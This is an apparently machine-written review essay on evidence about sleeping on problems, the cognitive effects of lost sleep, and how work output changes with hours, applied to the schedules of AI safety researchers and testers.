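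Brodt and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the magic-trick study, published another null result in 2018, *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving*. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021) reviews both studies. The two studies covered riddles, anagrams, spotting changes in pictures and other tasks, and a nap helped with none of them. In the 2018 study, a break in itself helped only with riddles.

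A more recent experiment tested memory generalization, a process that could explain how sleep helps, rather than problem solving itself. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for sleep-dependent memory generalization in a large online sample*, asked 137 people to learn where 160 images from eight categories appeared on a screen. They measured how far people's memory of a single image drifted towards the pattern for its category. If sleep extracts rules from separate experiences, we would expect it to increase this drift. Memories did become more general over twelve hours, but sleep did not increase the effect, and there was some evidence that it was larger after time spent awake.

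One possible explanation for the mixed results is that the unsuccessful experiments set too many problems at once. *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people given ten or more problems may not be able to incubate any of them well. Beijamini and colleagues set only one, a level in a video game where players use a crane to move boxes. To finish the level, a player has to realize that the crane can also pick up the game's character. People who had failed at it for ten minutes either slept overnight or spent the day awake, then tried again. Of the 21 who slept, 13 solved it, compared with 5 of the 21 who stayed awake (p = 0.013). The sleepers made their second attempt in the morning and the others in the evening, so time of day may have contributed.

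However, another study with a single problem found no benefit from sleep. Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, asked French participants how a girl could throw a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and the last part of the diagram is called the sky in France. After a 90-minute break, 4 of 20 people who had stayed awake solved the riddle, compared with 1 of 20 who had slept without reaching REM sleep and 5 of 44 who had reached it. These differences were not significant, and with only ten successes the study could not have detected a modest effect in either direction.

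Bieth and colleagues also measured how people represented the riddle, which most earlier researchers had only inferred from whether people solved a problem. Before and after the break, people rated how closely related the words in 190 pairs were, and the researchers used the ratings to build a network of ideas about the riddle. Words that people normally consider unrelated had moved closer together after REM sleep, compared with staying awake. Ideas that belonged to the obvious but wrong picture of the sky also seemed to become less central. The changes were small, and people again had not been assigned to REM sleep. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that sleep can alter how someone represents a problem, although the sleepers in this study did not solve the riddle more often.

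Bieth and colleagues propose that sleep may help people solve a problem only if the answer is already in the material they studied beforehand. This is true of the number reduction task, where every string contains the pattern, but not of a magic trick. The proposal would explain many of the results, but the video game is harder to fit because its solution required players to use a familiar tool in a new way.

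Expectation is another possible explanation, since earlier research suggests that sleep favours memories a person expects to need. Beijamini and colleagues told people they would get a second chance at the game, while the participants with the riddle did not know they would see it again. Another possibility, which Schönauer and colleagues acknowledge, is that people in the magic-trick study had too little time to become properly stuck. They had one minute for each puzzle and thirty seconds to think about each trick.

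All these explanations came after the results, and small samples could also produce such a mixture. The findings on sleep stages show how easily this can happen. In the video-game experiment, people who solved the problem had spent an average of 97 minutes in slow-wave sleep, compared with 67 minutes for those who did not. Lacaux and colleagues favour N1, Löwe and colleagues N2, and Bieth and colleagues REM sleep. A researcher who tests four stages separately, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a chance of about

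1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

of finding at least one "effective" stage even if none has any effect. This treats the four tests as independent, which they are not quite, but it shows why one significant stage in one small study is weak evidence.

### Playing sounds to people while they sleep

When studies compare sleepers with people who stay awake, participants know whether they have slept, and many have heard that they should sleep on a problem. Larger samples would not remove this weakness. Targeted memory reactivation avoids it because everyone sleeps. The experimenter links each problem to its own sound, plays some of the sounds quietly while the person sleeps, and then compares how that person does on problems whose sounds were played and problems whose sounds were not. In earlier research, such sounds improved people's memory of what they had learned with them.

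*Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders, Osburn and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 57 people. In the evening, participants tried puzzles for two minutes each, while a short piece of music or other sound played on a loop, until they had failed at six. They then slept at home with sensors on their foreheads. When the equipment detected slow-wave sleep, it played the sounds for three of the six puzzles. In the morning, participants had four more minutes for each of the six. Everyone did this on two nights, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which puzzles the computer had chosen.

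People solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose sounds had played during sleep and 20.5% of the others (d = 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.79). For someone with six puzzles of each kind, the difference is about two-thirds of a puzzle over two nights. Because the sounds contained no information about the solutions, this is the best evidence that what happens during sleep can affect whether a person solves a problem.

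Everyone in the experiment by Sanders and colleagues slept, so the result is not evidence that sleep is better than staying awake. The researchers also point out that they can't tell whether the sounds added to the processing of some puzzles or diverted it from the rest. If the sounds diverted it, people would have solved no more puzzles overall than after an undisturbed night. The researchers fixed their sample size in advance but did not preregister the experiment.

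Beijamini and colleagues tried the method with their video game and found no benefit. In a second experiment, 58 people heard sounds from the game during slow-wave sleep, REM sleep or while awake. The article reports that 56%, 58% and 57% of the three groups solved the level, but its own table lists 8 of 18, 8 of 19 and 9 of 21, or about 43% in each group. The published percentages match the shares who failed, and the statistical tests agree with the table. Either way, the groups did about equally well.

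The second experiment also weakens the evidence from the first, because people who slept in it did no better than people who stayed awake, although sounds may have affected both groups. In the two experiments combined, 29 of 58 sleepers solved the level (50%), compared with 14 of 42 people who stayed awake (33%). The 95% confidence interval for this 17-point difference runs from about −2 to 36, so the difference may be due to chance.

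### Dreams about unsolved problems

Most stories of discovery during sleep are about dreams. Konkoly and colleagues tried to make people dream about particular puzzles by playing the sound paired with each one during REM sleep. They recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows she is dreaming. The study produced usable data from 35 nights. Participants went to bed with four unsolved puzzles and instructions to work on a puzzle if they heard its sound in a dream. They could signal that they were doing so by sniffing in a set pattern, which the researchers could record.

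Playing a puzzle's sound made the puzzle appear in people's dreams more often but had no reliable effect on whether they solved it. The next morning, people solved 30% of the puzzles whose sounds had played and 22% of the others, a difference well within the range of chance.

The gain in solving appeared only in an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the data. They separated the 12 people who had dreamed more about the puzzles with sounds from the 8 who had not. The 12 solved 40% of the puzzles with sounds and 20% of the others (p = 0.046). Since the difference across all 20 people was only about 8 percentage points, the other 8 must have done roughly 10 points worse on the puzzles whose sounds they heard. There is no obvious reason why the sounds would hurt their performance, and dividing a small sample after seeing the data can easily produce one group that seems to benefit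 and another that seems to do worse.

People also solved more of the puzzles they had dreamed about (42%, compared with 17% of the others). This is a correlation, and people may be more likely both to dream about a puzzle and to solve it if they are already close to a solution or find that puzzle more interesting. Deliberate effort in lucid dreams seemed to be of little use. People solved only 1 of the 9 puzzles they had dreamed about lucidly, compared with 6 of the 13 from ordinary dreams.

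The results for dreams at the start of sleep are somewhat more encouraging. Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, used spoken cues to introduce a theme, such as trees, as people were falling asleep. According to Konkoly and colleagues, those who dreamed about trees then did better on creative tasks about trees than people who had thought about trees while awake or had napped without the cues. But producing ideas about a theme is different from solving a problem that someone has been stuck on.

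### Sleeping on a research problem

None of these experiments compared sleep with more work on the same problem. The people who stayed awake did jigsaws, read magazines or went about their day. The experiments therefore don't show whether a researcher should go to bed or stay up working. That depends mainly on how losing sleep affects her thinking the next day.

These findings are more useful for planning work around a night's sleep. If a researcher works on a difficult problem in the late afternoon and returns to it the next morning, the gap takes up no working time, so even a small and uncertain benefit makes this worthwhile. The same argument doesn't apply to naps, which take time from the working day. A tired person may have good reasons to nap, but a greater chance of insight isn't yet a reliable reason to do so.

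The kind of problem probably matters too. An alignment researcher who has read several hundred transcripts of a model's behaviour and suspects a shared pattern is somewhat like a person doing the number reduction task. She has already seen the evidence many times and needs to notice what it has in common. A colleague who is trying to define honesty for an AI system may have no such pattern to find, so his work is closer to the puzzles on which sleep made no measurable difference. But he has prepared far more than someone who has spent a minute moving matchsticks, and he knows that he will return to the problem.

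Researchers who sleep on a problem should not expect to wake up with the answer. Löwe and colleagues note that people often found the hidden rule only some time after they had resumed the task. In Sanders and colleagues' experiment, solutions came at a fairly even rate throughout the four minutes people spent on each puzzle in the morning. Whatever sleep contributed, people still had to work on the problem again to solve it, so researchers should also set aside time for it the next morning.

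## What lost sleep does to attention, reasoning and error

A researcher who works until three in the morning gains a few hours at her desk but thinks less well the next day. How much less well depends on the task and the number of short nights before it. After one short night, people are sleepy and less attentive but do about as well as usual on many other tests. After two weeks of short nights, they can be as inattentive as someone who has missed whole nights of sleep, and they may not notice that their attention has worsened.

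### One short night

*Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) combined 44 studies that gave healthy adults two to six hours to sleep. Afterwards they felt much sleepier (effect size 0.99) and did worse on tests of sustained attention, which typically involved responding to a signal for ten minutes. Their reactions were slower (0.51), and they had more lapses, meaning very late or missed responses (0.49).

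The review found no significant effect on working memory (holding information in mind and using it), holding back a response, or the speed of processing simple items. Larissa Wüst, who led the review, cautions that fewer studies had tested these abilities. The reviewers also acknowledged low statistical power and a bias towards slower reaction times in their data (AJMC, 2024). Lost sleep may therefore harm attention somewhat less than these figures suggest, and it could still modestly harm more complex thinking.

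### Two weeks of short nights

*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes the best-known experiment on repeated short nights. Healthy adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three nights with eight hours in bed, 13 of them spent four hours in bed each night for the next 14 nights, 13 spent six hours and 9 spent eight. They took a ten-minute attention test every two hours while awake, and any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

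Lapses were rare at first and stayed rare in the eight-hour group, but they increased steadily in the other two groups. On the seventh day, when participants took nine tests, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses, or six per test, and the four-hour group averaged 70 (Banks and Dinges, 2007, *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*). After 14 days, the four-hour group was approaching the daytime level of people who had stayed awake for 88 hours (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005, *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*).

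The researchers explained this growth with a simple model, in which lapses depend on the total time a person has spent awake beyond a daily limit. NIH's *Sustained Reduced Sleep Can Have Serious Consequences* (2003) gives their estimate that the average person needs 8.16 hours of sleep a day to stop the losses from accumulating. That leaves 15.84 hours awake. If we count all the time in bed as sleep, the excess over 14 days is:

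- Eight hours in bed: 14 × (16 − 15.84) ≈ 2 hours
- Six hours in bed: 14 × (18 − 15.84) ≈ 30 hours
- Four hours in bed: 14 × (20 − 15.84) ≈ 58 hours

A person who stays awake for 88 hours exceeds the limit by about 72 hours (88 − 15.84), so it makes sense that the four-hour group came close to that level. The six-hour group's 30 hours correspond to about 46 hours awake, or nearly two nights without sleep. The researchers fitted the model to these same groups, so the match doesn't confirm it independently. Van Dongen and Dinges mention a rival model in which people become more sensitive to sleep loss over time.

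Smaller cuts in sleep do less harm. Banks and Dinges describe a similar experiment with 66 people over seven nights. Those allowed seven hours in bed responded more slowly as the week went on but did not lapse more often, while those allowed nine hours stayed stable. Recovery may take longer than a weekend. In the 14-day experiment, two nights with eight hours in bed did not seem to reverse the losses fully, although Van Dongen and Dinges note that a few especially vulnerable people could explain this.

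### Misjudging one's own impairment

In the two-week experiment, people's ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then nearly levelled off, while their attention kept getting worse. Banks and Dinges describe each curve with a coefficient, which was close to 1 for lapses of attention and below 0.5 for sleepiness. If we read these coefficients as powers of the number of days t, lapses grew roughly in proportion to t, and sleepiness grew more slowly than √t. By day 4 of 14, a person would have had about 4/14, or 29%, of her final increase in lapses, but more than √(4/14), or 53%, of her final increase in sleepiness.

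At the end, when their attention was at its worst, people in both the four-hour and the six-hour groups said they felt only slightly sleepy. Sleepiness ratings levelled off in a shorter experiment too. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's average rating rose from 3.2 before the short nights to 4.7 after four of them, and was still 4.7 after seven.

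NIH describes the participants in the two-week experiment as unaware of how impaired they were. That goes slightly further than their sleepiness ratings support, because a person may feel only slightly sleepy and still know that she is making mistakes. But the ratings are a good reason not to rely on feeling fine. The risk of misjudging impairment is smaller after a single short night, because people feel very sleepy.

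Improvement with practice can also hide the harm from lost sleep. Participants in the two-week experiment repeatedly took an addition and subtraction test. The eight-hour group improved steadily, while the four-hour group hardly improved at all. But its scores did not fall, so without the eight-hour group for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that four hours in bed did no harm. A tester who is learning a new tool may get faster every week of a crunch and never find out how much faster she would have become with enough sleep.

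Banks and Dinges report that modest sleep loss badly impairs some people, while others show little impairment until the loss is severe, and that these differences are stable over time. A colleague who says she does fine on six hours may be right, but her own impression is weak evidence. A ten-minute attention test on several afternoons would be better.

### Which abilities suffer most

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on people who had gone 24 to 48 hours without sleep and grouped the tests by the ability each one measured. Negative numbers mean worse performance after sleep loss.

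| Ability | Typical test | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Respond whenever a signal appears | −0.76 (lapses) | −0.73 |
| Working memory | Hold items in mind briefly, then answer a question about them | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| Complex attention | Respond to some signals and ignore others | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Short-term memory | Recall a list of words | −0.38 | – |
| Processing speed | Match symbols to digits | −0.25 | −0.30 |
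| Reasoning | Solve logic or pattern puzzles | −0.13 | – |

The effect on reasoning was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.02. A night without sleep could therefore harm reasoning by nearly as much as an average break helps with problem solving. Individual results vary widely. Two studies of the same logic test found losses of more than 1.2, while two others are listed as having no effect. These tests are also very different from research because they use short questions with known answers.

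Repeated short nights seem to affect abilities in a similar order to total sleep loss. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* compared the two and found that both impaired sustained attention more than working memory and executive functions (the abilities people use to control their own thinking). Harder versions of the memory test were no more sensitive to sleep loss than easy ones.

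More recent reviews found that sleep loss also impairs two abilities that matter to researchers. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* found a moderate loss of inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself from making a prepared response. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* found that people who had lost sleep before learning something remembered it considerably less well (an effect size of 0.62). A researcher who stays up all night reading papers may therefore remember less of what she reads the next day.

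Lim and Dinges discuss three explanations for why some tasks suffer more than others:

- Interesting tasks hold a person's attention, while dull ones require her to keep supplying the effort herself. Sleep loss mainly reduces that effort.
- Sleep loss particularly impairs the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and in changing course.
- Sleep loss mainly causes lapses of attention, which then disrupt every other kind of thinking.

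These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for conceptual research. If interest protects people from the effects of sleep loss, an absorbing problem may be one of the safest things to work on when tired. If sleep loss particularly harms the prefrontal cortex, a tired researcher may still argue well within her current framing but fail to notice that she should abandon it.

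### The dispute about flexible thinking

An experiment by Yvonne Harrison and James Horne supports the more worrying possibility. They kept a small group awake through a night and had them play a marketing game that required them to revise their plans as new information arrived. The players still did well on a test of critical reasoning, but late in the period without sleep their play broke down, and they repeated decisions that no longer worked and had trouble seeing that the situation had changed. This resembles fixation, and Banks and Dinges also list perseveration, the tendency to keep returning to the same thought, among the effects of restricted sleep.

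Motomura, Iwayama and colleagues (2026), in *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed*, found no such harm. They tested 27 young men on the mornings before and after a night in which 13 had eight hours in bed and 14 had two. One test was to name ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. The other was to find as many ways as possible to build a given shape from the seven pieces of a tangram puzzle. The men who had two hours in bed were sleepier and reacted more slowly, but the change in their scores did not differ significantly from the other group's on either creative test.

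The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the nouns, the data were about five times as probable if short sleep had no effect as if it had one. For the tangrams, they were only about two and a half times as probable, which is very weak evidence of no effect.

The experiment was too small to rule out a loss of creative ability almost as large as the loss of simple attention after a whole night without sleep. Its groups were about the size of those in the median incubation study, so the standard error of d is again about 0.4, assuming that a person's scores on the two mornings correlate at 0.5. Even if both groups' scores had changed by the same amount, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.75 to 0.75.

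The two experiments may not conflict. Harrison and Horne's players had no sleep and had to give up a plan they were already following. Motomura's participants had some sleep and did short tests that required new ideas but no change of plan. Motomura and colleagues also cite a review of eight studies of creative tasks after a night without sleep. The review concluded that sleep loss tends to impair creativity, especially with words, but those studies were also small and of limited quality. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) describes the findings on decisions more generally as complex and inconsistent.

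One short night probably does little harm to a person's ability to produce ideas, but it may do more harm to her ability to change course. For a researcher on a conceptual problem, changing course may matter more.

### Trials of doctors' shifts

Hospitals have directly tested whether a workplace makes fewer errors when its staff work shorter shifts, which laboratory tests don't show. Junior doctors do skilled work through the night, often with very little sleep. Motomura and colleagues cite a study in which interns slept only about two hours during long overnight duties.

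In a Harvard trial published in 2004, interns in intensive care made fewer serious errors on shorter shifts than on traditional shifts of 24 hours or more. This fits the laboratory results, but later trials did not find the same benefit.

Two large American trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, randomly assigned training programmes to keep or relax strict limits on shift length. Patients did no worse under the relaxed rules. Both trials kept the limit on average weekly hours, so they did not test the effect of working more hours overall. They also measured outcomes such as deaths, which are less sensitive than a count of errors because senior doctors and nurses catch many mistakes before they harm anyone.

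The ROSTERS trial, in children's intensive care, found more serious errors when hospitals removed the longest shifts. But doctors on the shorter shifts also had more patients each, and when the researchers took this into account, the difference disappeared. This suggests the heavier workload caused the extra errors, but doesn't prove it, because the trial did not assign workload at random.

When a team shortens its hours without adding people or removing tasks, each person has to do more work per hour. If five doctors each cut their week from 80 hours to 64, their combined hours fall from 400 to 320, and they must work 25% faster to provide the same care. Better-rested doctors may still make more mistakes if they have to hurry.

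Shorter shifts also require more handovers, in which one doctor passes patients to another. Covering a day takes one handover with 24-hour shifts and two with 12-hour shifts. The doctor who leaves may forget to mention a test result, or may know from watching a patient all night that something is wrong but be unable to say what. Shorter shifts reduce errors only if they prevent more mistakes from tiredness than they add through handovers and extra work.

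A safety team that divides an evaluation into shifts has the same problem. A tester who has spent ten hours with a model may have noticed odd behaviour she has not yet written down. If she goes home and leaves only a list of completed tests, her replacement may never look into it. With shorter shifts, the team has to spend more time on proper notes and on overlaps in which both testers look at the model together.

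### The safety work most exposed

Long monitoring is the work most like the tests on which tired people do worst. A person might watch an AI agent for hours with nothing to hold her attention, and have only seconds to react if it does something forbidden. After a week of six hours in bed a night, participants in the two-week experiment lapsed about once every 100 seconds. Real monitoring has fewer signals and a different pace, so this rate doesn't predict how often someone would miss an alarm.

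Naps can help someone who has to cover a long period. Van Dongen and Dinges report that two-hour naps every twelve hours greatly reduced lapses in people who were otherwise awake for 88 hours. But people performed poorly just after waking, especially at night, so someone monitoring a screen should not go back to it straight from a nap.

Lost sleep can also impair careful checking. A reader can usually go back to the material, but she may not do so if she doesn't know she missed anything. Having a second person check helps less when both are tired. If two rested reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults will get past both. If tiredness raises each reviewer's rate to 20%, 4% will get past both, four times as many. Code is somewhat safer because automated tests catch some of the errors, but there is no similar check for a misread transcript.

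The evidence about decisions is weaker, but a decision made after many short nights combines several of these risks. For example, a team leader who has slept six hours a night for two weeks might have to decide whether a worrying test result should delay a release. She may have missed a detail in the result, and she may find it harder to give up a plan the team has been following. She probably feels only slightly sleepy, so she has little reason to ask someone else to decide unless the team agreed in advance that she should.

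## How output changes with hours worked

A researcher who gives up evenings and weekends rather than sleep can work long weeks and avoid most of the harm that short nights do. She may still achieve less in the sixtieth hour of the week than in the thirtieth, and whether the sixtieth is worth working depends on how much less she achieves in it.

### Total, average and marginal output

Total output, X(H), is everything a person produces in a week of H hours. Average output is that total divided by the hours worked, X(H)/H, which is what people usually mean by productivity. Marginal output is the extra output from one more hour of work, roughly X(H + 1) − X(H).

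The table gives invented figures for a tester who checks transcripts of a model's behaviour.

| Hours in the week | Transcripts checked | Average per hour | Extra transcripts per hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 2.0 | – |
| 50 | 95 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 103 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 105 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 101 | 1.3 | −0.4 |

Between 40 and 70 hours, her average output per hour falls by a quarter, and her marginal output falls by nine-tenths, from 2 transcripts an hour to 0.2. She still checks more transcripts in total at 70 hours than at 40, and her total falls only in the 80-hour week. She might reasonably work 70 hours if she has a deadline on Friday and nothing else to do, but not if she has any better use for the last ten.

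People often confuse output rising more slowly with output not rising at all. The subheading of Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014) says that work beyond 49 hours a week doesn't really improve output. In the study the article describes, output kept rising until past 60 hours, but more and more slowly.

### Munition workers in the First World War

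The best-known evidence on long weeks comes from a study of British munition workers in the First World War. When the war began, the government suspended its limits on hours in munition factories, and many men then worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee on the workers' health, whose investigators recorded hours and output. Almost a century later, the economist John Pencavel reanalysed their records in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). He relied mainly on 122 weekly averages from four groups in one large factory, where 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths made parts for shells. Their weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours and averaged 51.

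Hours varied with the army's demand for shells, and because of holidays, sickness, absence and shortages of raw material. Few of these reasons depended much on how keen a worker was. Most workers earned piece rates, so the factory counted their output carefully. A wartime law banned the informal limits that workers had often placed on output.

Pencavel fitted a straight line below 49 hours and a curve above it. In the units of his output index, the estimates are:

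X(H) = X(49) + 126.1 (H − 49), for weeks shorter than 49 hours

X(H) = X(49) + 126.1 (H − 49) − 4.53 (H − 49)², for longer weeks

Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours, so these workers produced as much per hour when they worked 45 hours as when they worked 35. Above 49, marginal output at H hours was 126.1 − 9.07 (H − 49). An extra hour at 55 hours added 57% as much as it did below 49, and an extra hour at 60 added 21% as much. Total output peaked at about 63 hours. A worker who went from 49 hours to 63 worked 29% longer and produced about 14% more.

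Beyond the peak the curve turns down, and a 70-hour week yields about as much as a 56-hour week. This is the most quoted result and the least secure. A quadratic curve is symmetrical around its peak, so its values at 70 and 56 hours have to match, whatever the workers did. Fewer than 20 of the 122 weeks were longer than 63 hours, and other curves that Pencavel fitted peak anywhere from 64 to 68 hours. Pencavel himself concludes more cautiously that output above 60 hours was not very sensitive to hours. That means the last ten hours of a 70-hour week added little output, but doesn't prove that they reduced the total.

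Pencavel also found that, for the same total weekly hours, workers produced about 10% less when they worked all seven days than when they had Sunday off.

He goes further and reports that six eight-hour days produced 1.4% more than seven ten-hour days, but his own coefficients contradict this. In the equation that includes Sunday work, the 70-hour week produces

144.2 × 21 − 3.71 × 21² − 858 ≈ 534

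units more than a 49-hour week without Sunday work, while the 48-hour week produces 144 fewer. The 70-hour week is therefore ahead by roughly a tenth. The figure of 1.4% appears if we subtract the Sunday loss from the earlier curve, which ignores Sundays. But weeks with Sunday work tended to be long, so that curve already includes part of the loss, and the calculation counts it twice. Even so, a tenth more output is a small return on 46% more hours and the loss of every day off.

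Two smaller sets of records show how much the curve depends on the job. Among 43 women who cut the ends off heavy shell forgings, output rose in a nearly straight line from 25 hours a week to 63, with no sign of a threshold. In hour-by-hour counts from the same kind of work, output per hour rose for the first four to six hours of a shift and then declined. Pencavel's quadratic estimate puts the women's hourly output at the end of a shift nearly a quarter below its peak. They were still producing in the last hour, so a shorter shift would have reduced that day's output.

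The weekly figures may also understate the harm from long hours. Workers made ill by long hours were absent, so the data came from the hardier ones. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) argues from the munition records that a long week leaves too little time to recover, which reduces performance in the following weeks. Comparing each week's hours only with that week's output would miss this later loss. This is a reason to expect less output from a fourth consecutive long week than from a single one.

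### Why hours and output move together

Long hours look more useful than they are if people both stay late and work faster during busy periods, or if the most motivated and capable workers also work the longest. Piece rates can have the same effect, because fast workers earn more from each extra hour and so have more reason to work longer. Projects that are going badly make long hours look less useful than they are, because people stay late to fix them.

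*Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) studied more than 10,000 professionals at an Indian IT company who began working from home during the pandemic. Their hours rose, their average output fell slightly, and their output per hour fell by 8–19%. The move home also brought more meetings and much less uninterrupted time, so the longer hours may not have caused these declines. People may instead have worked longer because they were getting less done.

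One way around the problem is to study a workplace where somebody else sets workers' hours for reasons unrelated to their performance. *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) uses data from a Dutch call centre for mobile phone customers. A planning department set the schedules from forecasts of customer demand, and agents' earlier performance did not affect them. The researchers followed 332 agents over 33,123 working days and compared each agent's longer days with their shorter ones.

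When an agent spent 1% more time on calls, she answered about 0.9% more of them. The number of calls was proportional to H^0.887, where H is the time spent on calls, so an agent who handled calls for six hours instead of three would answer about 85% more. Under this formula, marginal output is 89% of average output at every length of day, so it could not show a peak like the one in the munition data. The researchers also looked for thresholds and found none.

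The raw figures overstated the slowdown from longer hours by about half. Night and weekend shifts were shorter, and calls during them were quicker, perhaps because customers had simpler problems. The researchers corrected for this and other differences, which few studies of working hours can do so thoroughly. The estimated loss of speed from 1% more hours then fell from 0.175% to 0.113%.

The loss also depends on how Collewet and Sauermann defined hours. They counted only the time agents spent handling calls. When they counted all time at the workplace, including breaks, the loss disappeared and output was about proportional to hours. They think the first measure shows fatigue better, because breaks are partly recovery. But the second may be more useful to a manager deciding how long a shift should be, since a shift includes breaks.

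Agents in their first year slowed down almost twice as much as experienced ones. Call quality did not suffer, as the share of customers who called back within a week, 16% on average, fell by half a percentage point with each extra hour worked in a day. The agents may have slowed because they were tired or because they took more care. They averaged only 4.6 hours a day on calls, so the study is evidence that some slowing begins early, but not about what happens in an eleventh hour of work.

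### Teams of architects and engineers

The output of office work that requires judgement is harder to measure. *Enhancing Team Productivity through Shorter Working Hours* (Shangguan, DeVaro and Owan, 2021) uses records from a Japanese architectural and engineering firm, where teams of about 14 people designed buildings for fees agreed in advance. When the financial crisis of 2008–2009 reduced demand, the firm cut overtime rather than staff. Afterwards the teams earned 7.6% more per hour worked. More overtime was also associated with more frequent design defects.

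*Productivity and Labor Allocation Within Teams of Knowledge Workers* (Shangguan, DeVaro and Owan, 2023), a revised version of the study, attributes only about a third of the gain to individuals producing more per hour, so the gain does not prove that tired architects had recovered. The rest came from a change in who did the work. With fewer projects, the most productive people had time to do more of each one, and the teams needed less help from weaker members. The split comes from a simulation, and the individual share was 42% in the 2021 version, so neither figure is precise.

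These gains are also in output per hour, not total output. If an architect cuts her hours by 10% and produces 2.5% more per hour, she produces about 8% less in total (0.9 × 1.025 ≈ 0.92). The firm could accept that because it had fewer buildings to design.

In a summary for RIETI, the Japanese institute that published the first version, the researchers argue that overtime lowered productivity, rather than low productivity causing overtime. Part of their evidence is that the result holds when they use demand in the client's industry to predict overtime. This addresses the worry that teams work late because a particular design is failing. But demand may also affect fees and which colleagues are free to help, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. A safety team might instead conclude from the study that an extra hour from the person who understands the problem can be worth far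 more than one from someone who has just started on it.

### Trials of the four-day week

In these four-day-week trials, companies cut the working week to about 32 hours without cutting pay. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published the largest study so far in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, it covered 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. Each company first spent about eight weeks reorganizing its work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings. Employees answered questions about their well-being two weeks before the shorter week began and again six months into it.

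Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. HealthDay reports that burnout and job satisfaction changed most, and that the comparison group was about 290 employees at 12 other companies. *Here's What Happened When Thousands of Workers Tried a Four-Day Workweek* (Shibu, 2025) reports that nearly 70% of employees had less burnout. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people's answers vary from month to month, and close to half might have reported less burnout even if the shorter week had done nothing. The share also doesn't measure how much better they felt.

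The comparison group was a late addition. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* shows that the journal at first rejected an earlier version, with 2,134 employees and no comparison group, and reconsidered after the researchers appealed. All the reviewers of that version saw value in the question, but one pointed out that well-being might have changed with the season. The 12 comparison companies help answer that objection, but the other 141 had volunteered. Companies that volunteer may be richer, treat their staff better in other ways, or be able to hire people to cover the lost hours. The employees also rated themselves, knowing that a good result might let them keep their extra day off.

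The study did not analyse company-wide productivity. Fan points out that more than 90% of the companies kept the four-day week, which suggests they weren't worried about profits. The trials have since grown to 245 companies, which usually judged that they had maintained their productivity, according to Carroll Capital (2026), a magazine from Boston College, where Fan and Schor work. Nobody has checked those judgements against a common measure of output.

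Rest alone probably can't explain how companies could maintain their output after cutting the week from 40 hours to 32, which would require people to produce 25% more per hour. If the call-centre estimate held for a whole week, cutting hours by a fifth would leave 0.8^0.887, or about 82%, of the output, a gain of less than 3% per hour. Among the munition workers, reducing hours further below 49 a week didn't raise hourly output. If companies did maintain their output, most of the improvement must have come from reorganization, extra staff or better use of time that people had wasted. Schor thinks the promise of a day off forces companies to make changes they would otherwise postpone. That may be a good reason to offer one, but a team that already has few meetings has less to gain.

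A shorter week can also fail to reduce the work. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company that dropped its compulsory four-day week after some employees worked longer from Monday to Thursday and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays. Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* describes a new European project that may provide better evidence on such failures, since its data on about 390 firms and 12,000 workers will include companies where the experiment failed. Randomly assigning companies to shorter weeks, as Fan and colleagues have called for, would do more to settle the question.

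### From shells to research problems

A factory can measure its output by counting shells because each is worth the same. In conceptual research, half a proof may be worth nothing, and one idea may be worth more than everything else a researcher does that year, so her average output per hour means little. The number of hours in which she could have such an idea matters more, and a longer week may raise or lower it.

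A researcher might have fewer good hours in a day if hard thinking tires people sooner than making shells does. The call-centre agents slowed down even though they spent less than five hours a day on calls, and the newest agents, who found the problems least familiar, slowed down most. A researcher is likewise always a beginner at a problem nobody has solved. If so, she might have three or four good hours a day, and the rest would be of little use for finding a new way to frame the problem.

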